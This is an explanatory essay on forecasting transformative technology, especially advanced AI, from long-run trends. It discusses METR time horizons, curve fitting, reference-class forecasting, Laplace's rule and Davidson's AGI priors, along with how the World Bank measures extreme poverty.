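# Long-run progress trends as a guide to forecasting transformative technology

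## What the question is and what counts as a trend

A long-run trend is a persistent direction of change in a measured quantity over several decades or more. Examples include the share of people living in extreme poverty and the number of people using the internet. Economists and political scientists compile data on such trends mostly to describe the past, but forecasters also use the data to judge how a powerful new technology, today usually advanced AI, would change the world.

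They reason roughly that some measure of human life has improved for decades as new technologies kept arriving, so the next big technology will probably fit the pattern too. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives a frank version of this argument in his Cold Takes essay *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*. He thinks a person in the year 0 would have had little basis for predicting that more wealth and technology would make lives better. Over the last couple of hundred years they seem to have done so, for reasons he does not claim to understand, and he expects this to continue for at least the next few decades. He makes an exception for a dramatic acceleration of progress, which he would approach with caution, although that is the case in which people most want a forecast.

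Three records come up repeatedly in this argument, and people usually start them around 1980, roughly when regular household surveys across poor countries began.

Extreme poverty means living on less than $3.00 per person per day in 2021 prices, the international poverty line the World Bank has used since June 2025. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler 2026) estimates that the share of people below that line fell from around 60% in 1950 to about 10% today.

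Democracy has no natural unit, so researchers ask country experts to rate things like elections and press freedom. Democracy spread widely after the mid-1970s and then retreated. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* puts the level of democracy for the average person in the world back where it was in 1978.

Information technology covers telephones, computers, mobile phones and the internet. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 76% of the world's population now uses the internet.

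These three stand for material welfare, political freedom and technical change, which cover much of what people want to know about a society's future. They also have different shapes. Poverty fell a long way, democracy rose and then fell, and internet use is climbing towards a limit of 100%. Citing only one of them therefore partly determines the forecast.

### Arrival, spread and effects

The question "Will the pattern continue?" combines three forecasts: when a transformative technology will arrive, how fast it will spread, and whether its effects will be good. A trend can be strong evidence about one of these and no evidence about the others.

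*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a series from the Berkeley research non-profit METR, can help forecast when AI capabilities will arrive. METR pays specialists, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to complete a set of tasks and records how long they need. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human completion time, and reads off the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. This "50% time horizon" doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A forecast of when AI will manage a week-long programming task can start from that trend, but the series does not cover how many firms will use such a system or who will gain from it. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because the test tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, while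 most work involves other people and a lot of background knowledge.

A trend in time horizons tracks a proxy for transformative AI, so reaching a given horizon would not by itself show that transformative AI had arrived. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky regards extrapolating a long-running trend as one of the better ways to forecast. His easy case is world population, where extending the line gives an estimate of when it will reach 10 billion. No comparable measure exists for how transformative AI has become, so he suggests tracking an underlying factor, as one might watch a pan of water warm from 70°F to 150°F with no bubbles and still predict that it will boil at 212°F. The analogy is a good one, but the prediction depends on knowing the boiling point. A trend in time horizons is like the temperature readings, and the level at which AI becomes transformative has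 to be estimated from another source.

Steady doublings in AI time horizons need not mean steady gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They accept that the horizons have grown exponentially, but found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

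Internet use is evidence about how technology spreads, including how long a new digital service might take to reach people in poor countries, many of whom still lack the connection it would need. It doesn't show when the next invention will arrive or whether the effects of wider use are good. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) reports that internet freedom, meaning people's ability to find information and speak online without censorship or reprisal, declined worldwide for the sixteenth year running. Internet use grew over the same years, so adoption figures alone would not have revealed the decline.

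The fall in poverty, by contrast, is evidence about effects. Whatever caused it, very many poor people's material lives improved during a period of growth and technical change. But a household can rise above the $3.00 line because of fertiliser, a factory job or a government payment, so the series doesn't track any particular technology and can't be used to predict when one will arrive or spread.

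An optimist who cites falling poverty and a pessimist who cites METR's chart may both be right, because they are forecasting different things. But the forecasts still affect each other. If the arrival trend points to a sharp acceleration, the record of good effects comes from a world that changed more slowly than the one being forecast, which is why Karnofsky urges caution.

### Transformative technology and the forecaster's terms

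A transformative technology is one that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This standard goes back to Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) discusses it alongside looser definitions, including one that requires only "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" and does not specify what counts as radical. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that transformative change of any size must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.

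Electricity passes that test, since removing it now would probably kill a great many people. So do nuclear weapons, which permanently changed the calculations of great powers. Neither is transformative on the stricter definition, because neither remade the whole of human life as farming did. The personal computer and the internet don't qualify either. With the possible exception of AI itself, no transformative technology has appeared since 1980, so the trends since then in the three records above show how the world behaved without one.

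Extrapolation means forecasting by assuming that a past rate or curve of change continues. The forecaster has to choose what to extend, and different choices can give opposite forecasts. The world poverty rate has fallen for 75 years, and extending that line gives a further fall. Mahler instead extends each country's current path separately and gets a world rate that rises by 2050, because many of the countries with the most poor people are making little progress and populations are growing fastest in poor countries.

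The forecaster also has to choose a base period, the span of past years from which to estimate the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for one series: 196 days from 2019 onwards, 131 days for systems released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. Over a year, those rates multiply the time horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. The choice soon mattered for one forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts that the rate since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that its author guessed 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at around 12 hours in February of that year, though the estimate is imprecise because the test had so few very long tasks.

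Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar past cases and setting aside the details of the case at hand. These past cases are called the reference class. For example, someone taking the outside view on when a new railway will open looks up how late earlier railways were and ignores the project's own schedule. The usual argument for starting with the outside view is that the details of a case make it easy to talk oneself into anything. For advanced AI, the reference class might be every digital product since 1980. It might be the general purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which start with much room for improvement and end up with many uses across the economy. Or it might be just the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which match the definition best but provide only two cases.

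A structural break is a point at which the process producing a series changes, so that earlier data mislead. The industrial revolution is the standard example. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote, describes it as a phase transition in which "the old parameters no longer hold". Structural breaks are the main difficulty in forecasting transformative technology from trends, because a technology that deserves to be called transformative is, almost by definition, a candidate for causing one. The more transformative the technology, the less useful the earlier data are, though how much less will vary from series to series. For example, a technology could radically change economic growth while its own spread was still limited by cables, incomes and laws, as the spread of earlier technologies was.

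### Linear, exponential and logistic curves

Most extrapolations use one of three curves. In each formula $y$ is the quantity and $t$ is time.

$$\text{Linear:}\quad y(t) = a + bt$$

$$\text{Exponential:}\quad y(t) = a\,e^{kt}$$

$$\text{Logistic:}\quad y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

A linear series starts at $a$ and adds the same amount $b$ every period. An exponential series starts at $a$ and is multiplied by the same factor $e^k$ every period, so it doubles every $\ln 2 / k$ periods. A logistic series is S-shaped. It rises slowly, then fast, then levels off at a ceiling $L$, and it grows fastest at the turning point $t_0$, when it is at half the ceiling.

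The trouble for forecasters is that the early part of a logistic curve is almost exactly an exponential. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show why from the equation for the logistic's rate of growth:

$$y'(t) = k\left(1 - \frac{y(t)}{L}\right)y(t)$$

The bracket slows growth as $y$ approaches the ceiling. When $y$ is 1% of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.99, so the series grows at 99% of the pure exponential rate. The table shows four series that start at 1. The linear one adds 1 each period, the exponential one doubles, and the two logistic ones have the same initial growth rate as the exponential but different ceilings.

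| Period | Linear | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 16.0 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 6 | 32.0 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 16 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

Anyone can rule out the straight line by period 3. At period 5 the exponential and the lower logistic still differ by only 3%, and real measurements are seldom precise enough to detect that difference. For example, METR's estimate for one 2025 model was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. By period 15 the exponential is more than thirty times as high as the lower logistic.

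Better data would not always help. Sandberg and colleagues construct S-curves that are perfect exponentials until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, even unlimited error-free observations would not reveal the ceiling. They also fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it unfolded. Until the real turning point arrived, the estimates kept falling close to the date of the fit. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting methods, describes a related bias in which fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and noisier data make this worse.

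METR's series has already produced a dispute of this kind. METR fits an exponential because it sees no slowdown and because small changes in the data would greatly change the ceiling of a logistic. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic to the same horizons and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Their curve passed closer to the points than METR's did, but that is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge, because the two fits minimise different errors. Theirs measures error in raw minutes, which gives the latest and longest horizons most of the weight.

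A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. The fitted turning point was in mid-2025, when the best systems had horizons of about an hour and three-quarters, so the fitted ceiling was between three and four hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

That ruled out the particular curve, but Ge and colleagues' more general argument survives. They proved that if several technologies multiply one another's effects, and each follows its own logistic with a later turning point than the last, the combined series grows roughly exponentially, at a gradually falling rate, and flattens only after the final turning point. On this account, AI's exponential growth comes from a succession of technologies, in which training models to reason step by step took over as gains from scale ran down, and it lasts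 as long as someone keeps finding the next one. They never claimed that the data alone could rule out an exponential. The 12-hour result is compatible with their account, and also with a single logistic whose ceiling is far higher. METR's chart can't do much more to distinguish the two for now, because its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

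## The case for starting from the trend, and the problem of choosing comparable cases

Forecasters often can't tell from early data which curve a series will follow, so they need a starting point. The best argument for starting from the past record comes from research on ordinary projects, which measured the errors planners made when they ignored that record.

### The outside view in ordinary projects

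In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum about judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone how long a full draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done after reaching the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He also rated this team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

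*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traces such mistakes to a habit of treating each problem as unique. The team had taken the inside view, which means forecasting from the plan and its details. Even the expert did so until Kahneman asked about other teams.

Kahneman later explained in McKinsey Quarterly that the inside view misleads because a plan can fail in many ways, most of them too unlikely to plan for. If a project faces 50 independent mishaps with a 3% chance each, the chance of at least one is 78%. Nobody can list all 50 in advance, but the final costs and completion dates of earlier projects reflect the mishaps that occurred. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, argues in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) that the outside view therefore accounts for even the problems that no planner has thought of.

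*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. Planners needed this procedure because they tended to underestimate costs. In Flyvbjerg's data on transport projects, rail cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more, and forecasts did not improve over 70 years. Random errors would average out near zero, so Flyvbjerg attributed the overruns to optimism and to planners who understate costs to win approval.

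Reference class forecasting was first used in practice in 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The line's promoters put the base cost at £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Half of comparable rail projects had overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. From these overruns, and without having to predict what would go wrong, the consultants reviewing the scheme estimated that it would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

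Managers usually reply that their project is different. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate their project's uniqueness from one to ten. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher, though uniqueness had no clear link to delays. This evidence of bias is limited because the managers gave their ratings after the projects had finished, so some may have called a project unique because it had gone over budget. The costs of projects that really are novel may also be harder to estimate.

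Reference class forecasting has mostly done well in tests. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found several in which the method beat conventional estimates, including work on 420 public buildings in Turkey. But in one comparison it did better only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Applied to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, it would have stopped some good dams as well as some bad ones. Forecasters also face a trade-off over the size of the class, because a broad class such as "roads" provides plenty of data on very mixed projects, while a narrow one provides good matches but too few of them.

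Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss outcomes without precedent, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. These limitations are much more serious for a transformative technology than for a railway, since most railways are new only to the places where they are built.

### Karnofsky's argument from the record of progress

Karnofsky applies similar reasoning to the whole world, which he compares to a ship. He uses "rowing" to mean advancing science, technology and economic growth without a particular destination in mind. He sees good reasons to distrust the idea. Many of its supporters are investors and founders who get rich from it, and the harms of wealth and technology, such as environmental damage and new catastrophic risks, are about as easy to list as the benefits.

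He finds the record of the last two centuries persuasive, even though he can't explain it. Similarly, Kahneman's expert could forecast a long delay without knowing what had held up the other teams.

But the expert could recall a number of teams and Flyvbjerg had 172 finished roads, whereas Karnofsky has the history of only one world. Its two centuries of progress are a single case, because each year inherits its institutions, knowledge and wealth from the year before. He also finds it hard to imagine much of that progress without deliberate efforts to share the gains, such as civil rights movements, social safety nets and foreign aid. So the record comes from societies that pursued growth and fought over how to distribute it. Anyone who extends it to a new technology is also forecasting that efforts to share the gains will continue and still work.

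### How long an unexplained trend should last

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much weight to give an unexplained run of successes. In his example, someone who knows nothing of astronomy has seen the sun rise on each of $n$ days and wants to know the probability that it will rise tomorrow.

The same method works for a trend. Suppose that each year the trend continues with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of other years. Suppose also that, before any data come in, every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After $n$ unbroken years, high values of $p$ have become more plausible, and the probability density for $p$ is $(n+1)p^n$. The chance of $m$ further years is $p^m$ averaged over that density:

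$$\int_0^1 p^m\,(n+1)\,p^n\,dp = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 40 years of progress, the rule of succession gives a 41/42, or 98%, chance of one more year. The chance of ten more is 80%, of 40 more 51%, and of a hundred more 29%. Starting the count 200 years ago would raise the chance of 40 more years to 83%. On these assumptions, 40 years of progress are much stronger evidence that progress will continue for another year than for another 40.

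The uniform prior has a large effect, although it looks neutral. It implies that the trend had a 50% chance of breaking in the first year, before anyone had seen any data. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, puts more weight on values of $p$ near 0 and 1. With that prior, the chance that the trend lasts 40 more years is about 71%. A forecaster can't determine from the 40 years of data which prior to use.

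The other assumptions are harder to defend. Years of progress are not independent, because a single long boom or durable peace can produce dozens of them, and losing it could end the run at once. A constant $p$ also rules out a structural break. If a new technology changes the odds, the past 40 years are evidence only about the old odds. The calculation therefore suits a world in which nothing transformative happens, which is not the case that interests forecasters of transformative technology.

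The formula also applies to only one series at a time. Poverty has been falling long enough to provide a long run to enter, but democracy has no run because it is back at its 1978 level on V-Dem's measure. A forecaster who applies the formula only to poverty therefore learns nothing about progress in general.

### Davidson's forecast of when AI would arrive

The best-known use of this reasoning in AI forecasting predicts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by extrapolating from past failures to build it. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, asked what someone should expect if they knew only how long researchers had tried to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not succeeded. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

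AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson rejected that figure because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects seldom succeed that quickly. The results also depended on the unit of time, and counting in months instead of years raised the ten-year chance to 99%.

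His remedy was to replace the 50% with a more sensible chance of success in the first year, $1/N$. He also let the forecaster vary the start date, how quickly failures lower the estimate, and what counts as one attempt. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures count, the chance of AGI in the next $m$ years after $n$ years of failure is:

$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

Setting $N=2$ gives Laplace's 20% again, and $N=300$ gives 4%. The forecast depends almost entirely on $N$, so Davidson used four reference classes to estimate it. The table shows his first-year chances and the resulting forecasts if each calendar year since 1956 counts as one attempt.

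| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
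| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |

He had the best data on mathematical conjectures but thought they were the least similar to AGI. Technologies that transformed society are more similar, but he could count only two. He called all four arguments fairly weak.

Davidson also tried counting attempts by researchers' working time and by computing power instead of by years. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain a larger share of all the effort, which raised the forecasts. He combined the versions using weights he chose by intuition and got a probability of 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

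A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the model by the research institute Epoch AI, said the model was useless because AGI has no clear "first trial" to which anyone could assign a probability. Davidson had anticipated a similar objection, arguing that the yearly trials are only a way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might need. When he modelled AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order, the yearly chances started much lower but came within a factor of two of his own estimates after a few decades. This answers the objection about trials, but $N$ is still a guess.

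If 2021 to 2026 count as six more years of failure to develop AGI, the version of Davidson's forecast with $N=300$ lowers the chance of AGI in the following year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. Over five of those years, METR's time horizons doubled every seven months, growing nearly 400-fold. Davidson deliberately left out all evidence of how close AGI was. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the day were so far from AGI, but it now makes them look too low.

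One of Davidson's conclusions has held up better. He showed that the decades without AGI are only weak evidence that it is far off, though people often took them as a sign that it must be. In his framework, someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have believed, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, concluded that more specific arguments that transformative AI would arrive this century did not face an enormous burden of proof. His own estimates in 2021 were over 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

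### Several reference classes fit every case

Karnofsky's essay also illustrates how much a forecast's starting odds can depend on the choice of comparable cases. He put the chance that this is the most important century in human history at 15% to 30%, mainly because of AI. A sceptic can answer by counting centuries. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, so the starting odds for any one of them are small. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the odds fall below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky replies that a century would be this important if it launched a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. If that has a 10% chance of happening in the next 10,000 years, the odds for each century are about 1 in 1,000. This changes the starting odds by a factor of 10,000 without using any evidence about AI.

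The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this problem in 2008. Hanson treated AI as the next change, after farming and industry, to speed up economic growth. Yudkowsky distrusted such comparisons. He held that a reference class needs a larger sample of much more similar cases, and that anything less is an analogy. Daniel Kokotajlo endorses this standard in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021).

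Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks people use the term "outside view" for so many methods that it obscures which one they are using. He found them using it for extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The good evidence for reference-class forecasting then makes people trust the other methods, which nobody has tested in the same way, so he would drop the term and name the specific method.

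Kokotajlo is right that the term "outside view" borrows authority. Extending the world poverty rate is extrapolation from one series, whereas Flyvbjerg's results come from comparing a project with many finished ones, so they don't show that extrapolation works. One reviewer of Kokotajlo's post replied that people misuse "truth" and "entropy" too, but nobody should give up those words. Another reader still found it helpful to separate reasoning from patterns from reasoning about mechanisms, as long as nobody assumes that reasoning from patterns has scientific backing. Keeping the term does no harm if the forecaster also states the reference class and the number of cases in it.

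Forecasters still have to choose a reference class. Davidson used several and reported the spread, which is honest but can leave a range as wide as 1% to 18%. *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025), from Flyvbjerg's group, has a more useful suggestion for managers who can't find a comparable project, which is to break theirs into parts that do have comparisons. A forecaster can do the same with a transformative technology. Dozens of earlier technologies bear on how fast a new one will spread to poor countries, but only the agricultural and industrial revolutions bear on how people fare when a technology remakes society. The outside view therefore deserves a lot of weight in forecasting how fast the technology will spread, and not much in forecasting how people will fare.

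### Observers see only the histories they survive

Any record of the past has survivors as its authors. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out what follows from this in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Suppose that a catastrophe had a probability $P$ of happening in some past period, and that humanity had a probability $Q$ of surviving it. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in the record is:

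$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If the catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening and people had a 10% chance of surviving it, it would appear in only 9% of the histories with survivors. As the chance of survival, $Q$, falls to zero, so does that share, however dangerous the period was. A record with no catastrophes is therefore weak evidence that the period was safe from those nobody would have survived.

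The argument does little to undermine the three trends since 1980, because people survive rises in poverty and military coups and can record them, and the data include many of both. It does matter when someone applies the rule of succession to human survival, reasoning that the next technology probably won't destroy humanity because none has so far. Some philosophers reply that our existence is evidence that the risks were low, since a low-risk world is more likely to contain observers. Others deny that one's own existence can serve as evidence in this way, and the disagreement is unresolved.

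Observer selection can also affect estimates of when AI will arrive. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about Davidson's work, pointed out that the number of people interested in this question has been growing. If it grows exponentially until AI arrives, half of all such people live within the last doubling period, so someone asking now should expect AI fairly soon. This conclusion depends on the assumed growth in interest, which might instead peak and fade long before AI arrives. Most of the people asking would then be far from its arrival.

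### How far the dispute is about history

Perhaps no technical evidence could settle which historical cases to use for comparison. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the disagreement over transformative AI is mostly about history and technological change. They set aside whether the effects would be good or bad and ask only why people expect a transformation.

They distinguish transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, from skeptics, who doubt that AI will live up to such expectations. They class the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a strong transformationalist, who considers this change inevitable, and Bostrom as a weak one, who considers it likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but prefer other curves, while strong skeptics think long-range forecasts of technology have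 little meaning or use.

Fisher and Severini trace the split to three questions. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and would we recognise it? Over what span of time does it make sense to forecast technology? Will technological growth be exponential, steady or stagnant? They think science can't prove an answer to any of these, and that transformationalists have more to prove because they need a favourable answer to all three.

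Trend forecasts have failed both when they assumed accelerating progress and when they assumed growth would level off. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal output and predicted that the pace of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a leading critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use in the United States and expected it to level off around 72%, but it has since reached about 92%. Both men chose their curves because of general beliefs about how change works.

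Even so, Fisher and Severini underrate what evidence can do. An economic forecast doesn't depend on whether a machine is truly intelligent, because a system that does people's work will affect wages either way. Measurement can also rule out particular curves, as when METR ruled out, within two weeks, the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' fit. Fisher and Severini are more convincing about time spans, since no experiment can settle whether a forecaster should consult the last 40 years or the last 10,000. The burden of argument doesn't fall only on transformationalists, because by Davidson's arithmetic, a confident skeptic about arrival also needs a strong prior belief about how long such inventions take.

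Fisher and Severini also point out that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. States and companies that believe AGI is inevitable have a reason to race for it, and the race makes AGI more likely. Flyvbjerg noticed a mild form of this in construction, where contractors may spend a reserve because it is there. He could recommend tighter contracts, but someone who publishes a date for AGI has no such control over its readers.

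## The fall in extreme poverty since 1980, from household surveys

Of the three records, the poverty record is the best evidence of how very poor people have fared as technology advanced. Economists have also projected it forward several times, in forecasts precise enough to check. Both the record and the forecasts depend on how the World Bank turns household interviews into a single global figure.

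### How the World Bank builds a world poverty rate

The figures come from surveys in which interviewers ask a sample of families about their income or, in most poor countries, their consumption. Statisticians convert the amounts into international dollars using purchasing power parity (PPP), a rate estimated from price data that shows how much local currency buys what one dollar buys in the United States. If a farmer consumes goods worth 45 units of local currency a day and the PPP rate is 18 units to the dollar, the farmer lives on $2.50 a day.

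Countries run their surveys in different years, so the Bank has to adjust the results to a common year. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains that the Bank takes the growth of GDP or household spending from a country's national accounts and assumes that everyone's income grew at that rate. If the farmer's country has grown by 3% a year for the seven years since its survey, the estimate becomes $2.50 × 1.03⁷, or $3.07. The farmer is then above the extreme poverty line in the statistics, although there has been no new survey.

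The last step is to count the people below the line in each country and add them up. If country $j$ has $N_j$ people and a share $h_j$ of them are poor, the world rate is:

$$H = \frac{\sum_j N_j h_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

Lining up is the weakest step, because consumption tends to grow more slowly in household surveys than in national accounts. Chandy, Ledlie and Penciakova (2013), in *The Final Countdown*, a study for the Brookings Institution, estimated that it grew only 81% as fast, and only 54% as fast in India. At 81%, the farmer would be on $2.96 and still poor. The problem affects many countries. Mahler (2026), in *A New Framework for Measuring Progress*, reports that the latest poverty survey is more than five years old in 60% of low- and middle-income economies. Some countries have had no usable survey at all, including North Korea and Somalia in 2013. The usual remedy is to assume the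 regional average, but Chandy and colleagues suspected that this missed many poor people in those countries.

New surveys can change the estimate of global extreme poverty by more than poverty itself changes in a year or two. In September 2026 the World Bank (2026) cut its estimate of the number of extremely poor people in 2024 by 22.5 million, mainly because a new survey in South Asia replaced an extrapolation. It estimates that the number fell by about 13 million between 2024 and 2026.

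### The poverty line and the change of June 2025

The World Bank bases the international poverty line on the lines that poor countries set for themselves. To compare these, the Bank finds the level of consumption that reproduces each country's official poverty rate. Ethiopia's official rate in 2015 was 23.5%, and 23.5% of Ethiopians lived on $2.59 a day or less, so Ethiopia's line counts as $2.59. The Bank then takes the median for low-income countries. In 2025 it had lines for 23 of them, with a median of $3.04, which it rounded to $3.00.

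The previous line was $2.15 in 2017 prices. Replacing it in June 2025 raised the 2024 count by 125 million people, to 817 million, though nobody had become poorer. New price data and surveys, especially an improved survey in India, showed that the poorest people consumed more than the Bank had thought. If the line had risen only with US inflation, to $2.38, the count would have dropped by about 150 million, to 540 million. But the line rose further, adding about 277 million people, because several low-income countries had raised their own lines, mostly after better surveys recorded higher incomes.

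A series that combines figures published before and after June 2025 will therefore show a jump in poverty that never happened. Old forecasts will also look worse than they were if they are compared with the new figures, because they used a lower poverty line.

### Poverty rates since 1981, with and without China

The quiz site JetPunk reproduces a consistent series of extreme poverty rates from 1981 to 2017, based on the World Bank's former poverty line of $1.90 a day in 2011 prices. Multiplying these rates by world population gives the approximate number of people in extreme poverty.

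| Year | Share below $1.90 | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 42.7% | 1.9 billion |
| 1990 | 36.2% | 1.9 billion |
| 2000 | 27.8% | 1.7 billion |
| 2010 | 16.0% | 1.1 billion |
| 2017 | 9.3% | 0.7 billion |

The share of people living in extreme poverty fell throughout the period, but in the 1980s population growth offset the fall, so the number of poor people hardly changed. The share fell fastest after 2000.

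Measured poverty is higher on the current $3.00 line. The World Bank's *Poverty & Inequality Update* (2025) counts 2.3 billion poor people in 1990, or 43% of the world's population. The latest year with enough surveys is 2024, when 824 million people, or 10.1%, were poor. The Bank estimates 9.8% for 2026, based on growth projections.

China accounts for much of the fall in extreme poverty, as Our World in Data (2026) shows with poverty rates that exclude China. The headcounts outside China in this table are those rates multiplied by population figures.

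| | 1990 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 43%, 2.3 billion people | 10%, 0.8 billion people |
| World outside China | 33%, 1.4 billion people | 12%, 0.8 billion people |

About 940 million people in China left extreme poverty, but the rate in the rest of the world also fell by nearly two-thirds. When India is excluded as well, the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* (2026) calls the remaining progress "much more modest". A large part of the fall therefore comes from two countries, so a forecaster has fewer independent cases than the number of countries in the data suggests.

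### The basic-needs dispute

Some researchers think the Bank's price conversion exaggerates the fall. PPPs reflect the prices of everything people in a country buy, including cars and restaurant meals. If those get cheaper while grain and rent get more expensive, a poor family's income can rise in international dollars while the family eats less.

The economic historian Robert Allen proposed an alternative in the *American Economic Review* in 2017. He asked what it would cost, at local prices, to stay alive and reasonably healthy. For food, he found the cheapest diet that provides enough of each nutrient. If food $i$ costs $p_i$ and contains an amount $a_{ki}$ of nutrient $k$, and a person needs $b_k$ of that nutrient, the problem is to choose quantities $x_i$ that solve:

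$$\min_{x \ge 0} \sum_i p_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_{ki}\,x_i \ge b_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

Allen then added the cost of basic housing, clothing and fuel, with more fuel in cold climates. He counted a household as poor if it couldn't afford the total. This method doesn't require PPPs, and with it he found much more poverty than the Bank did, especially in Asia.

Michail Moatsos, another economic historian, extended this approach to most of the world and to earlier years. Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan, who argue that market reforms have done less for the poor than people think, drew on his estimates. They report that the share of people unable to meet basic needs fell only from about 23% in 1980 to 17% in 2011, while the number rose from 1.01 billion to 1.20 billion. The share fell by about 0.2 percentage points a year, compared with nearly one point a year on the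 $1.90 line. If the slower trend continued after 2011, the rate would not reach 3% until the 2080s.

Most of the disagreement about the starting level concerns China. On the $1.90 line, nearly nine in ten Chinese people were poor in 1981. Sullivan, Moatsos and Hickel put the average for 1981 to 1990 at 5.6%, because the state kept food and housing very cheap, and find that poverty rose to a peak of 68% during the reforms of the 1990s. China had about 22% of the world's people in 1981, so this difference accounts for about 18 points of the roughly 20-point gap between the two estimates of the world poverty rate.

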